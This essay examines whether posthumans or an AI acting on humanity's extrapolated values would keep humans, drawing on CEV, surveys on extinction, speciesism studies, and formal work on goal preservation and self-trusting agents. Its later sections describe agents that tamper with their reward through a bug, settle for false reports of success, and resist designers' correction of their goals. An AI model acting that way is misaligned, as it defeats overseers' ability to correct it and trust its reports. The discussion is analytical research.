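# Whether Posthumans Would Value Humans, and Whether Current Values Can Survive Reflection

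## The argument and the questions it raises

Whether posthumans would value humans is a question in the philosophy of the long-term future, and much of the writing on it comes from people who think about artificial intelligence. A posthuman is a descendant or successor of humanity whose abilities or nature differ greatly from those of people today. It might be a biological creature, an upload (a human mind running on a computer) or an artificial mind. Most people today care about other people and would like that concern to last, but it is unclear whether it would last in beings who knew far more than anyone does now and had thought for far longer about what matters.

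The worry is that such beings would conclude that humans are not worth keeping. They might be humanity's own descendants, or a powerful machine that people build and instruct to act on the wishes they would have after ideal reflection. The machine might find that those wishes do not include keeping the people who gave the instruction. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom discusses a related case, in which a morally driven machine fills the universe with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom would be inclined to prefer a world in which the machine spares the Milky Way as a preserve, and he thinks this preference "consistent with placing great weight on morality". The mathematician Häggström (2014) doubts that it is, arguing that the two worlds differ only in what happens inside the Milky Way, so the good done everywhere else has no bearing on the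 choice between them. In either case, the machine could replace humans without thinking them worthless, if it had a better use for the space.

Reflection here means examining one's own values with more knowledge, argument and self-understanding, and revising them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, gives examples. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. A campaigner who wants green shoes outlawed, and believes her motive is pure goodness of heart, might change her mind if she saw a printout of her own emotions and found a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them.

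How well a value holds up under reflection depends partly on whether it is terminal or instrumental. People hold a terminal value for its own sake and an instrumental value only as a means to something else. Someone who valued humans only because they keep the power stations running would stop valuing them once machines did the job, with no need for a moral argument.

A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want after idealised reflection. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, illustrates the idea with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's extrapolated volition is to have box B. Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI act on humankind's extrapolated wishes where they agree, and calls this proposal coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

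### Four steps

A short argument answers the worry.

1. Present humans value humans.
2. They also value continuing to do so.
3. A correct extrapolation of their values respects both.
4. So an agent that acts on a correct extrapolation need not eliminate humanity.

Caring about humans may not be enough without step 2, because people often give up a value on reflection when they would rather not have it. The campaigner against green shoes gives up her cause because she does not want to choose her causes out of bitterness. Her second-order value, a value about her own values, works against a first-order one. According to step 2, people's second-order values support their concern for humans. They want to go on caring, so they have a reason to keep the concern when they examine it. This is a claim about what people want, and it does not depend on the general theory of goal preservation, which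 holds that agents tend to protect their present goals because a change would make those goals less likely to be met.

The argument depends on what "respects" means in step 3. If it means only that the extrapolation starts from both values and discards neither without a reason the holder would accept on reflection, then step 3 is close to true by definition, but the conclusion may not follow. If some consideration would move every reflective person to give up on humans, a correct extrapolation would drop the concern for them, and elimination might be unavoidable. If "respects" instead means that both values survive extrapolation intact, with enough weight to decide what happens, the argument would support a stronger conclusion than the one it draws, but only by assuming most of what is in dispute. A defender needs an intermediate claim, that reflection as such does not force out the concern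 for humans, which is substantive and cannot be settled by the definition of extrapolation.

### How little "need not" promises

Let R stand for "the agent acts on a correct extrapolation of present human values" and E for "the agent eliminates humanity". The strongest form of the worry is that R makes E inevitable, written □(R → E), where □ means "necessarily". Step 4 denies this. Its claim, ¬□(R → E), is equivalent to ◇(R ∧ ¬E), meaning that there is at least one possible case in which the agent acts on a correct extrapolation and humanity remains. A guarantee of survival would be the far stronger claim □(R → ¬E). Someone could therefore accept step 4 and still think that elimination would follow in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred.

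It is easy to imagine the kind of case step 4 needs. Arbital suggests that nearly all humans, if their values were extrapolated to the limit, might still want not to become paperclips, even if they never agreed about pizza toppings. Yudkowsky also imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence or paperclips, but who still would not want anyone to build a machine that tiled the solar system with paperclips. These judgements about people are plausible, and although they do not cover every route reflection might take, they make it hard to maintain that wisdom alone must lead to elimination.

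Yudkowsky promised no more than this. He listed "defend humans" among the motives for CEV, but conceded that the procedure could in theory do arbitrarily awful things if it failed to draw out what is good in people. He also discussed appointing a Last Judge, one broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no before anyone irrevocably started the machine. Survival alone would not satisfy most people who care about humanity. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* mentions the possibility that future humans have terrible lives they cannot escape, and an agent could keep humans in that condition without eliminating anyone.

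### Extrapolating the living and predicting their descendants

The four steps describe what people alive today would want under certain conditions, which is different from forecasting what people will want. One correspondent asked Yudkowsky whether extrapolation meant treating the wishes of current and historical humans as a data set and extending the trends. He replied that he meant modeling each individual mind in detail and then applying upgrades to the model, such as adding new knowledge, having the person sit down and think for a year, or seeing what opinion the person holds after growing up for fifty years. The result is a fact about people alive today, even if none of them lives through those fifty years. A forecast would have to account for wars, accidents, fashions and anything else that changes minds.

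Arbital gives two reasons not to simply ask an AI what civilisations will think in a thousand years. The AI's own actions would affect the answer, and if it did nothing, everyone might by then have accidentally left themselves in a state of bliss while trying to modify their own brains. Even an accurate prediction of that future would be a poor guide to what people want now. Extrapolation therefore needs a standard for which changes in values count. Arbital suggests counting those that come from learning facts, considering more arguments and understanding oneself better.

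The distinction also affects how much reassurance moral history offers. In *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, the pseudonymous writer cousin_it questioned the claim that extrapolating from the values of Archimedes and of a twenty-first-century American should give similar results. The claim seemed to assume that values have mostly progressed since Archimedes rather than drifted (changed in ways their earlier holders did not choose or would not endorse), and cousin_it asked for evidence of progress other than that modern values look better by modern standards. One reader replied that the claim needs no such assumption, because Archimedes and the American might be about equally far from an extrapolated volition they share, and Archimedes might even be nearer. The reply seems right, though it leaves open whether they share one at all. By the same reasoning, evidence that extrapolation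 would turn out well gives us little reason to expect that history will.

Another difference is that a forecast about posthumans concerns their own values, while the four steps concern the values of the people who came before them. Arbital's version of CEV extrapolates only humans who exist now. It includes animals, the dead and minds elsewhere in the universe only if living humans, on reflection, would want to include them, and the same presumably goes for posthumans who do not exist yet.

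### Prediction, design and authority

Discussions of the subject tend to conflate three questions: what posthumans would value (prediction), whether anyone can make present values last (design), and whether present people should make them last, when others will have to live with the result (authority). The four steps don't settle any of these, because they concern an agent that acts on a correct extrapolation of today's people. Actual posthumans may be nothing like that agent, people may not know how to build it, and it may be wrong to put it in charge.

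Suppose everyone now alive would, after ideal reflection, want humanity preserved. But their descendants edit their own brains for unrelated purposes, lose interest in ordinary humans and use the land for something else. All four steps of the argument can still be true. The prediction that posthumans would value humans has failed, and so has any attempt by their ancestors to pass on that concern, but it does not follow that the ancestors had no right to try.

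Artificial successors could produce the same result faster. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, summarises Bostrom as finding no special reason to think that a superintelligence would share human goals, because its intelligence would have a different origin. This prediction about machines in general does not conflict with the four steps, since such a machine might not act on anyone's extrapolated volition.

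The mismatch can also favour humans. Perhaps people today would lose their attachment to their own kind if they reflected ideally, while their actual descendants never reflect that hard and keep ordinary humans around out of affection or habit. That case would count against step 3 without threatening humanity.

Design and authority can also exist without each other. Arbital suggests that the ancient Greeks, given a superintelligence to instruct, would have told it to optimise for glorious deaths in battle. Even if the engineering had succeeded completely, everyone born since would have had grounds for complaint. People can also have every right to pass on humane values but no means of doing so. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* raises the possibility that such values exert little control over the future even though humanity survives.

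Yudkowsky was sympathetic to both sides of the authority question. He asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagined how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists, he thought, would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He also wrote that at least some of the key decisions rightfully belong to people now living, though later generations could rethink them. The two views are compatible only if whatever the living decide leaves room for that rethinking.

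### Where the objections strike

Critics can object that step 1, "humans value humans", is too vague to support the argument. According to *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, most people do not ask whether a smarter species ought to replace humanity; they just don't want a rogue superintelligence to kill them, their families or their friends. This concern for particular people may not extend to wanting humanity as a whole to continue indefinitely. Step 1 may also be false for successionists, a minority who think it acceptable or good for other minds to replace humanity. A commenter replying to cousin_it distinguished a person's underlying preference from their present beliefs about it. If the two can differ widely, what people say they value does not establish what they value.

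Step 2 is open to people who care about humans but do not want to keep that concern against their own better judgement. They would rather care about whatever turns out to deserve concern.

Step 3 draws the most criticism. The essay *CEV: a utilitarian critique* argues that a mind could be extrapolated in astronomically many ways, with wildly different results. If so, "correct" may not pick out any one of them. Yudkowsky acknowledged that extrapolating far enough might produce something too powerful and alien for the present person to comprehend. Ideal-adviser theories define a person's good by what a perfected version of that person would advise. A reader of the Arbital entry raises Sobel's objection to these theories, that the perfected self might find the ordinary life so inferior that it would recommend death. Others hold that impartial reflection would show a preference for one's own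 species to be a prejudice.

The hedonium case counts against the move to step 4, because an agent can keep valuing humans and still trade them away for something it values more. Combining many people's wishes raises another difficulty, because what most individuals would want on reflection may not determine what an agent acting for all of them does. Yudkowsky thought it a real possibility that a selfish 80% of extrapolated humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%.

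Some objections don't dispute any of the four steps. Two of them, that successors could have alien goals and that concern could fade a little in each generation, raise problems of prediction and design. A third, that the living have no business deciding for everyone who comes after them, is about authority. Another reader of the Arbital entry illustrated it with a parent of many children who claims a share of influence for the people who would have existed in future generations. The entry defends counting only people now alive on the grounds that this is simple and includes everyone in the current political process. That may well prevent a fight among the living, but it does little for anyone born later.

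## What people value when they value humans

Someone who says she values humans may mean her sister, the species *Homo sapiens*, the human sense of humour, or anyone who can be happy or miserable. In ordinary life she rarely has to say which. A cure for malaria, for example, saves particular people, helps the species, keeps alive more people who have a sense of humour, and prevents much misery. The four concerns lead to different choices when something better than humans is available, so the first step of the argument, that present humans value humans, has at least four meanings.

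### A painless replacement

Suppose happier beings painlessly replace all humans. This could happen suddenly, with everybody dying in their sleep on the same night and the successors taking over the next morning. Or it could happen gradually, with everybody living a full life, nobody having children, and the successors inheriting the world from the last generation. In both cases, the successors really are happier, there are as many of them as there would have been humans, and they last as long as humanity would have.

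People who care only about particular living people have a strong objection to the sudden replacement, because their sisters and friends lose decades of life, even if they die painlessly. Their objection to the gradual replacement is much weaker, because nobody they know dies early. Some will mind having no grandchildren, which is a real loss to them. The desire for grandchildren can also keep a species going for a very long time without anyone caring about it as a species, because each generation loves its children and wants them to have children of their own.

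People who care about the species have a reason to object in both cases, even if the successors are happy. Their concern is also fairly easy to satisfy, since a few thousand humans on a reserve would preserve the species.

Whether someone who cares about human traits should object to posthuman successors depends on what those successors are like. They might love each other, tell jokes and wonder about the stars. They might also be happier than humans because they never miss anybody and are never curious enough to be disappointed. It is hard to say how much a being that could not grieve could still love.

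Caring about welfare, no matter whose it is, gives no reason to object to a gradual replacement and some reason to speed it up. It even permits the sudden replacement if the successors' extra happiness exceeds what the dead have lost. People who think morality requires making people happy, but not creating additional happy people, would disagree about the sudden replacement. They count the lost decades of life against it and don't count the happiness of beings who would otherwise never have existed in its favour.

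| What a person cares about | Sudden replacement | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Particular living people | Strong objection | Little or no objection |
| The human species | Objection | Objection |
| Human traits | Objection only if the successors lack them | Objection only if the successors lack them |
| Welfare, whoever has it | No objection if the gain is large enough | No objection |

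Most people probably have several of these concerns at once, so the relative weight of each matters a good deal. An agent that considered only welfare could replace everybody and claim, with some justification, to have respected something people valued. Care for particular people protects those now alive but not anyone who might have been born in 2300. Care for the species therefore gives the most direct support to the claim that a well-instructed agent need not eliminate humanity, but it may be a weaker feeling than the other three.

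### Keeping what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) that a person can consistently value something and refuse to replace it with a better version. He distinguished valuing a thing from valuing the value it contains. A curator who would burn a good painting whenever this produced a slightly better one cares about the amount of beauty on the wall and treats each painting as a container for it. Someone who values the painting itself wants it to survive. Cohen concluded that people have a reason to keep existing valuable things, beyond any reason they have to maximise the value in the world. He also recognised a more personal attachment, such as his own to an old pencil eraser that he would not have swapped for a new one.

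Cohen did not think this reason overrides everything else. A person might rightly give up a valuable thing for something far better, and Cohen, a socialist, did not want to conserve injustice.

If he is right, people can refuse to exchange humans for slightly happier beings without being mistaken about happiness. How far this protects humanity depends on which existing thing they value. If they value each living person, the reason stops applying when the last of those people dies, so the gradual replacement can go ahead. If they value humanity as a whole, the reason applies to both replacements. Neither version offers much protection against an agent that wants to turn the galaxy into hedonium, because the gain would be enormous.

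Cherishing humanity also differs from cherishing a monument. The philosopher Johann Frick holds that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that people can respond to such value by protecting a thing without wanting more things like it. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, agrees that this works for the Great Sphinx of Giza, which can last without new sphinxes. But because humans die, she compares humanity to a forest, which nobody can preserve without planting trees. Anyone who takes Cohen's attitude to humanity as a whole must therefore want at least some people to have children.

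In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler imagines a world in which everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early, yet he conjectures that people would lose heart, because much of what they do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, has a point only if other people exist later. If he is right, people depend on future strangers more than they usually notice. Scheffler's *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) adds reasons for wanting humanity to continue that do not depend on anyone's attachments. According to Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024), Scheffler thinks that the value of humanity itself gives people reason to extend the chain of human generations indefinitely, in conditions that allow humans to flourish.

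In Scheffler's infertile world, humanity dies out as it does in the gradual replacement, but no successors follow. Adding successors might satisfy some people's hopes for their work but not others'. A composer might be satisfied if the successors listened to music, but a cancer researcher would take little comfort in successors who could not get cancer. Scheffler's conjecture explains why people want somebody to carry on what they have started, but it is less clear that this somebody has to be human.

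### When humanity has ended

If people want humanity to continue, it matters what would count as its end. The simplest definition of humanity is all living humans, but Finneron-Burns describes cases that make this look inadequate. A catastrophe might leave one man and one woman who could feed themselves but could not rebuild the population. A virus might destroy everyone's ability to reason. Every human might lead a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. *Homo sapiens* survives in each case, but she doubts this would reassure people who worry about extinction. They seem to want reason, culture and flourishing to survive as well.

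One response is to drop the biological condition. Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020) about threats to humanity's future, would extend the word to any new kinds of moral agent that humans give rise to. On either definition, humanity could continue as uploads or conscious machines after the last human died, so the replacement case might not involve humanity's extinction. The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further. He argues that artificial successors would have significantly better lives than humans, and that people should therefore engineer their own extinction to free resources for these successors.

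Finneron-Burns thinks humanity requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. If machines replaced humans, she would count humanity as extinct, even if the machines could do everything humans can. She considers it no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans simply to die out.

She accepts that anyone who holds this view has to explain why bodies matter, and she uses a distinction from Bernard Williams to do so. Whether humans or robots have these abilities may matter to us, because we feel kinship with our own kind, even though it makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos.

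This modest claim suits the first step of the argument, which needs only a value that people have, not one built into the universe. But a definition cannot show that replacement would be bad. Someone who cares only about love and humour could agree that humanity, by this definition, had ended, and still be content with its successors. Also, if flourishing is part of what humanity is, then humanity has already ended in the world where everyone is wretched. An agent that killed those people would not be ending humanity, even though anyone who loved one of them would think there was still something left to protect.

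### The price in welfare

Fanciullo grants that most people without strong utilitarian leanings will be attracted to the idea that humanity has some value of its own, beyond the welfare of the people in it. But he rejects this idea and argues that only the welfare of future lives makes it bad for humanity to end.

Fanciullo's argument compares extinction with possible futures. If everyone in the future would be miserable forever, extinction seems better. Defenders of a special value for humanity can agree, since they want future people to flourish or at least to have lives worth living. He supposes they would also judge extinction better than a future in which every life is just barely not worth living. But if every life is just barely worth living, it seems better that humanity continues. If we change the better future into the worse one, one life at a time, at some point continuing stops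 being better than extinction. If only welfare counts, this happens when the good and bad lives exactly balance.

Defenders of a special value of humanity have to say how bad the future must be before continuing is no better than extinction. Suppose the balance of welfare has only just become negative. If continuing is no better than extinction even then, the special value is negligible, because it cannot make up for the difference between one slightly good life and one slightly bad one. If continuing is still better, the special value outweighs some net misery, and its defenders must say how much, a question to which Fanciullo sees no principled answer.

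Fanciullo also considers the reply that extinction and a slightly unhappy future might be imprecisely equal, as Einstein and Bach were in genius. Neither was the greater genius, but they were not exactly equal, because one more paper by Einstein would not have put him ahead. Fanciullo thinks this reply only moves the problem, since a defender must still say at what point survival becomes worse than extinction.

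The demand for an exact point seems too strict. People often weigh values against each other without having an exchange rate between them. Someone may value a friendship without being able to say how much money would make up for missing the friend's wedding. Fanciullo is also objecting to a different claim, one about what makes extinction bad. The first step of the argument is only that people value humans, which they can do without having decided exactly how much.

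In the replacement case, the successors are happier than humans, so choosing humans means giving up some happiness. If people's attachment to humanity gave way as soon as it meant any loss of welfare, it would not keep humans around for long.

### How many people object to extinction

Most people think human extinction would be bad, but a substantial minority do not. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 78% of 183 Americans called it bad when they had to choose between "bad" and "not bad". In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), participants judged extinction in the next hundred years and could call it bad, good, or neither. In 2022, 69% of 185 Americans answered "bad", as did 70% of 143 Chinese participants in 2023 and 66% of 251 Americans in 2024. Between 6% and 9%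 thought it would be good, and the rest chose neither.

The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. Most pictured a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, but on average they considered extinction bad even without any. Yet when the Americans surveyed in 2024 ranked eight social issues by importance, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Some may have ranked it low because they thought extinction unlikely, as their median estimate was a 5% chance this century.

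Schubert and colleagues adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to find out whether people mind the deaths in an extinction or the loss of the future. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was larger between the first two outcomes or the last two. Someone who picks the last two finds extinction uniquely bad. The final fifth of the deaths matters more to them than the first four fifths, presumably because nobody can recover from extinction.

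The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the task. One replaced humans with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. Another reminded people that humanity could have a long future if it survived. In the most optimistic version, survival led to a very long future without war, crime or depression, in which people were much happier than today. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

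| Version of the task | British sample (1,251) | US sample (855) | Oxford students (196) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not included |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not included |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not included |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

In the basic version, most people respond to the deaths, as one would expect if they care most easily about particular people. The sterility version has no early deaths, which makes it much like Scheffler's infertile world. It doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad, but the rise in the American sample was not statistically significant. Another sample consisted of 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad even in the basic version, and 95%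 did when the future was very good.

The very good future may have had a large effect because it is happy, long or human, or because the description of extinction in the same version adds that all human knowledge and culture would disappear. In the study of 183 Americans, people who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse (a correlation of 0.51), which suggests that welfare plays some part. But the same people were lukewarm about whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, averaging 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7. People who simply wanted as much happiness as possible would have scored much higher.

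None of these versions included non-human successors in the happy future. In their 2024 survey, Coleman and colleagues defined extinction as no human being ever living again, and did not ask about possible successors. A respondent who called that outcome bad while imagining a nuclear war might not object to humans being replaced by happier beings.

Schubert and colleagues also found that people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures the tendency to resist the first answer that comes to mind, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This may be weak evidence that concern for humanity's future grows when people think harder, but resisting a tempting wrong answer to a puzzle is very different from examining one's own values.

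### How much of the preference people learn

The preference for humans over other species is easier to test than the wish for humanity to continue, and it seems to be much weaker in children than in adults. In *Children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2020) asked 207 children aged five to nine and 222 American adults which of two sinking boats they would save, with the option of saying that they could not decide. When one boat held a human and the other a dog, 85% of adults saved the human and 8% the dog. Among the children, 35% saved the human, 28% saved the dog and the rest could not decide. When the choice was between one human and a hundred dogs, 61% of adults still chose the human, while 71% of children chose the dogs. Children favoured humans over pigs, but less than adults did (with one of each, 57% of children and 93% of adults saved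 the human).

These answers might have reflected a fondness for dogs more than a moral view, so a second study asked 61 children and 64 adults what a man who always does the right thing would do. The pattern was similar. The children also did not seem to think more highly of animals' minds than adults did, since both groups in the first study gave similar ratings of the intelligence of humans, dogs and pigs and their capacity to suffer.

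Wilks and colleagues conclude that adults' strong preference for humans may be an ideology that people pick up from society, probably in adolescence. The evidence is indirect, because they tested no adolescents. They found no significant change between the ages of five and nine, and inferred the later rise by comparing children with adults. A preference that appears late could also come from maturing. But children who regularly spent time with dogs favoured humans over dogs less, which suggests that experience plays some part. The participants were mostly white and from cities, and children who grow up around livestock might answer differently.

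Adults could favour humans because of their intelligence rather than their species. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) separated the two with a story about a magical snowfall that had made some humans and some monkeys very smart and others much less so, but left them all equally able to feel emotion and pain. The participants were 64 adults and 58 children in the United States and 91 adults and 94 children in Spain, with all children aged six to ten. They chose whether to save a human or a monkey, and each response was scored −1 for the human, 0 for being unable to decide and +1 for the monkey.

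When the human and the monkey were equally smart, adults averaged −0.62 in the United States and −0.60 in Spain, while children averaged −0.14 and −0.18. Adults therefore give weight to species membership itself. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, a review of earlier experiments, reaches the same conclusion from cases in which the animals have greater mental capacities than the humans, or the humans can no longer suffer.

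The participants also chose between a really smart human and a monkey smarter than any human. The adults were close to evenly divided, at −0.20 in the United States and −0.09 in Spain, while the children clearly favoured the monkey, at 0.41 and 0.45. This choice is closer to the replacement case than anything in the extinction surveys, and it suggests that adults care about both species and traits, but that species matters less to them as the rival becomes more capable. However, the choice involved a single rescue. A person could save one brilliant monkey, knowing that billions of humans remain, and still refuse to let such monkeys replace humanity. The monkey was also smarter than the human, whereas the successors in the replacement case are happier.

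If adults acquire much of this preference from the people around them, it is less safe to assume that successors who grow up in different company would have it. Wilks and colleagues think a strong preference for humans might already be less common in a culture where more people were vegetarian and adolescents had more friendly contact with animals. Being learned wouldn't make the preference a mistake, since people also learn to be fair to strangers.

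## Why an agent tends to keep the values it has

According to step 2 of the argument, people who value humans also want to go on valuing them. Someone could want this because humans will be better off if she keeps caring about them, or because wanting to keep caring is part of caring. The difference matters when somebody offers to look after humans better than she can, on condition that she stops caring about them.

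### Judging a change by present values

Writers on artificial intelligence often describe an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose an agent has the utility function U and could replace it with another, U′. It has to decide before the change, when U is the only standard it has. So it compares how well it expects things to go, by U, in each case:

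switch only if E[U | switch to U′] > E[U | keep U]

Here E stands for the expected value. The agent will follow the plan that does best by U if it keeps U, and the plan that does best by U′ if it switches. By the standard of U, no plan can beat the best plan for U, so switching gains nothing by itself and usually loses something. How happy the agent might be with its new life after switching plays no part in the decision.

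For example, let U count units of human flourishing. The agent expects to produce 100 units if it keeps U. If it switched to caring about coral reefs, it would still produce 20 units as a by-product, which is 80 fewer. Now suppose somebody offers the agent something in return for switching. The agent would refuse an offer worth 30 units, because the expected total would be only 50, but accept one worth 90, because the total would be 110.

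The donor has to offer human flourishing, such as hospitals that it will build whatever the agent does later. Money would be worth much less, because the changed agent would spend it on reefs. If the agent has calculated correctly, humans gain 10 units from the deal. But if the hospitals turn out badly, the changed agent will no longer care enough to fix them, so the agent should allow for this risk when it decides how much to ask for.

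*Preference stability*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the usual illustration. Gandhi does not want people to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill. If he knows what the pill does, he refuses it, because he expects that he would murder people after taking it. The entry applies the same reasoning to an agent that only wants as many paperclips as possible. By default, such an agent would not make itself stop wanting paperclips, because there would then be fewer of them. Goal preservation would therefore help humane posthumans stay humane, but it would also discourage indifferent ones from becoming humane.

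Another LessWrong writer, erratio, imagines a pill that makes murder seem acceptable but leaves Gandhi's other values alone, and asks what could persuade him to take it. For example, he might be the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a disastrous AI. If Gandhi wants as few murders as possible, stopping the AI is a very large side payment and he should take the pill. But erratio's Gandhi objects to his future self doing things that make his present self uncomfortable, so he might refuse whatever he is offered. A utility function can represent this Gandhi too, if it gives a terrible score to every outcome in which he kills. The derivation works for either Gandhi, but it does not establish which of them most people resemble.

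*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) is the best-known general statement of goal preservation. It argues that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless explicitly counteracted, so the claim allows for exceptions. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that resists learning to care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But a very poor system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones if the alternative was destruction. In the example with human flourishing, a threat of destruction could reduce the value of keeping U from 100 to 0. The agent would then switch without any payment, because switching would still yield 20 units.

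### When the reasoning works

An agent with a utility function reasons like this only under certain conditions, which Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, an agent chooses an action at each moment and can also choose the utility function it will have at the next moment. They compare three kinds of agent, which differ in how they evaluate the future.

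| Agent | Which goals it uses to judge the future | Whose choices it expects in the future | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goals | Its present or future self's | Changes its goals |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present self's | May change them by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Its future self's | Makes only harmless changes |

In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1, whatever happens on the board. The hedonistic agent types the command. If each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1, the most the agent could obtain in total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, this is 10. The command guarantees that maximum, so the agent no longer has any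 reason to play good chess. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its score.

The ignorant agent judges the future by its present goals but doesn't realise that the command would affect how it plays. It expects to keep playing well either way, so it is indifferent to typing the command. The realistic agent knows that it would play worse and counts the lost games against the change, so it doesn't type the command.

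Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions), every later policy it adopts will also be optimal by its original goals. Suppose the agent's current policy is optimal but would have it switch to a policy that chooses badly after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, this switch lowers its expected utility. Switching to the original policy instead would have been better, so the current policy was not optimal. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had already argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent would not choose to modify its utility function. As Everitt and colleagues point out, his result shows only that some optimal policy involves no self-modification, whereas theirs covers all optimal policies, including any that break ties arbitrarily.

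To preserve its goals, an agent must therefore foresee what a change will do and judge it by its present goals. Even then, the agent might tamper with its evidence. The proof does not rule out a chess agent that reprograms the board to report victories, and an agent that still cared about humans might likewise settle for false reports that they were flourishing. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that agents can avoid deluding themselves if their utility functions refer to their model of the world and not directly to what they observe.

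A realistic agent will also resist its designers' attempts to correct its goals if they gave it the wrong ones. If learning would gradually change its utility function, it will want to stop learning. This seems to be a problem for reflection, since an agent that protected its concern for humans this well would refuse to examine that concern in any way that might alter it.

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) offers a way out. His agent is uncertain which utility function is the right one and has a rule for updating its opinion as evidence comes in. It gives each action a the score

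Σₕ P(h | a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

where h is a possible history of its actions and observations. In words, it considers how likely each history is, then evaluates that history with whatever mixture of utility functions the evidence in it would support. Such an agent can learn without changing its goals, because the rule for learning belongs to its goals.

People who would rather care about whatever turns out to deserve concern are like Dewey's agent. Goal preservation gives them a reason to protect their openness to argument, but it protects their concern for humans only if the arguments support that concern.

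### Trusting a successor

An agent that wants its values to last also has to know whether its future self, or a successor it builds, will act on them. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff describe a difficulty for agents that rely on proof. In their example, a parent agent acts only when it has proved that the action will serve its goal. It wants to build a child that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms. The parent cannot check all of the child's decisions in advance, because a child whose decisions it could all foresee would be no smarter than the parent. So it has to reason more generally that the child will do only what it has proved to serve the goal, that whatever the child proves is true, and that whatever the child does will therefore serve the goal.

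But the parent cannot prove that whatever the child proves is true. Since they share the same axioms, this would mean the parent proving that its own proofs are reliable, which Löb's theorem rules out. The theorem says that if a system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" for a statement φ, it can already prove φ. A system that could prove that conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1.

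Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then φ is true".

1. Suppose that L is provable. The system can then prove "if L is provable, then φ is true", because that is what L means. It can also prove that L is provable, because it can check the proof. From these two results it can prove φ.
2. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if L is provable, φ is provable too.
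3. Now assume that the system can also prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true". Together with step 2, this gives "if L is provable, then φ is true".
4. But this is L. The system has therefore proved L, so L is provable, and φ follows.

An agent can prove that a successor with weaker axioms is reliable. But that successor would need a still weaker successor of its own, and after finitely many generations no usable axioms would be left. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes the same difficulty in a machine that considers rewriting its own code, since the machine cannot even affirm that its current reasoning is sound. Weaver suggests, among other things, restricting which parts of its code the machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that standard logics of knowledge and belief also become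 inconsistent when they include self-referential sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid this.

The obstacle may matter less to agents that do not insist on proof. Hibbard suggests estimating the probability that an AI system will fail and minimising it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to reasoning with probabilities. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it has the opportunity to modify that self and does not prefer to. They study agents that do what they would have wanted to commit to in advance. If such an agent chooses all its future responses at once, and the results depend only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues do not find this result very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything at the start never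 has to rely on a later decision.

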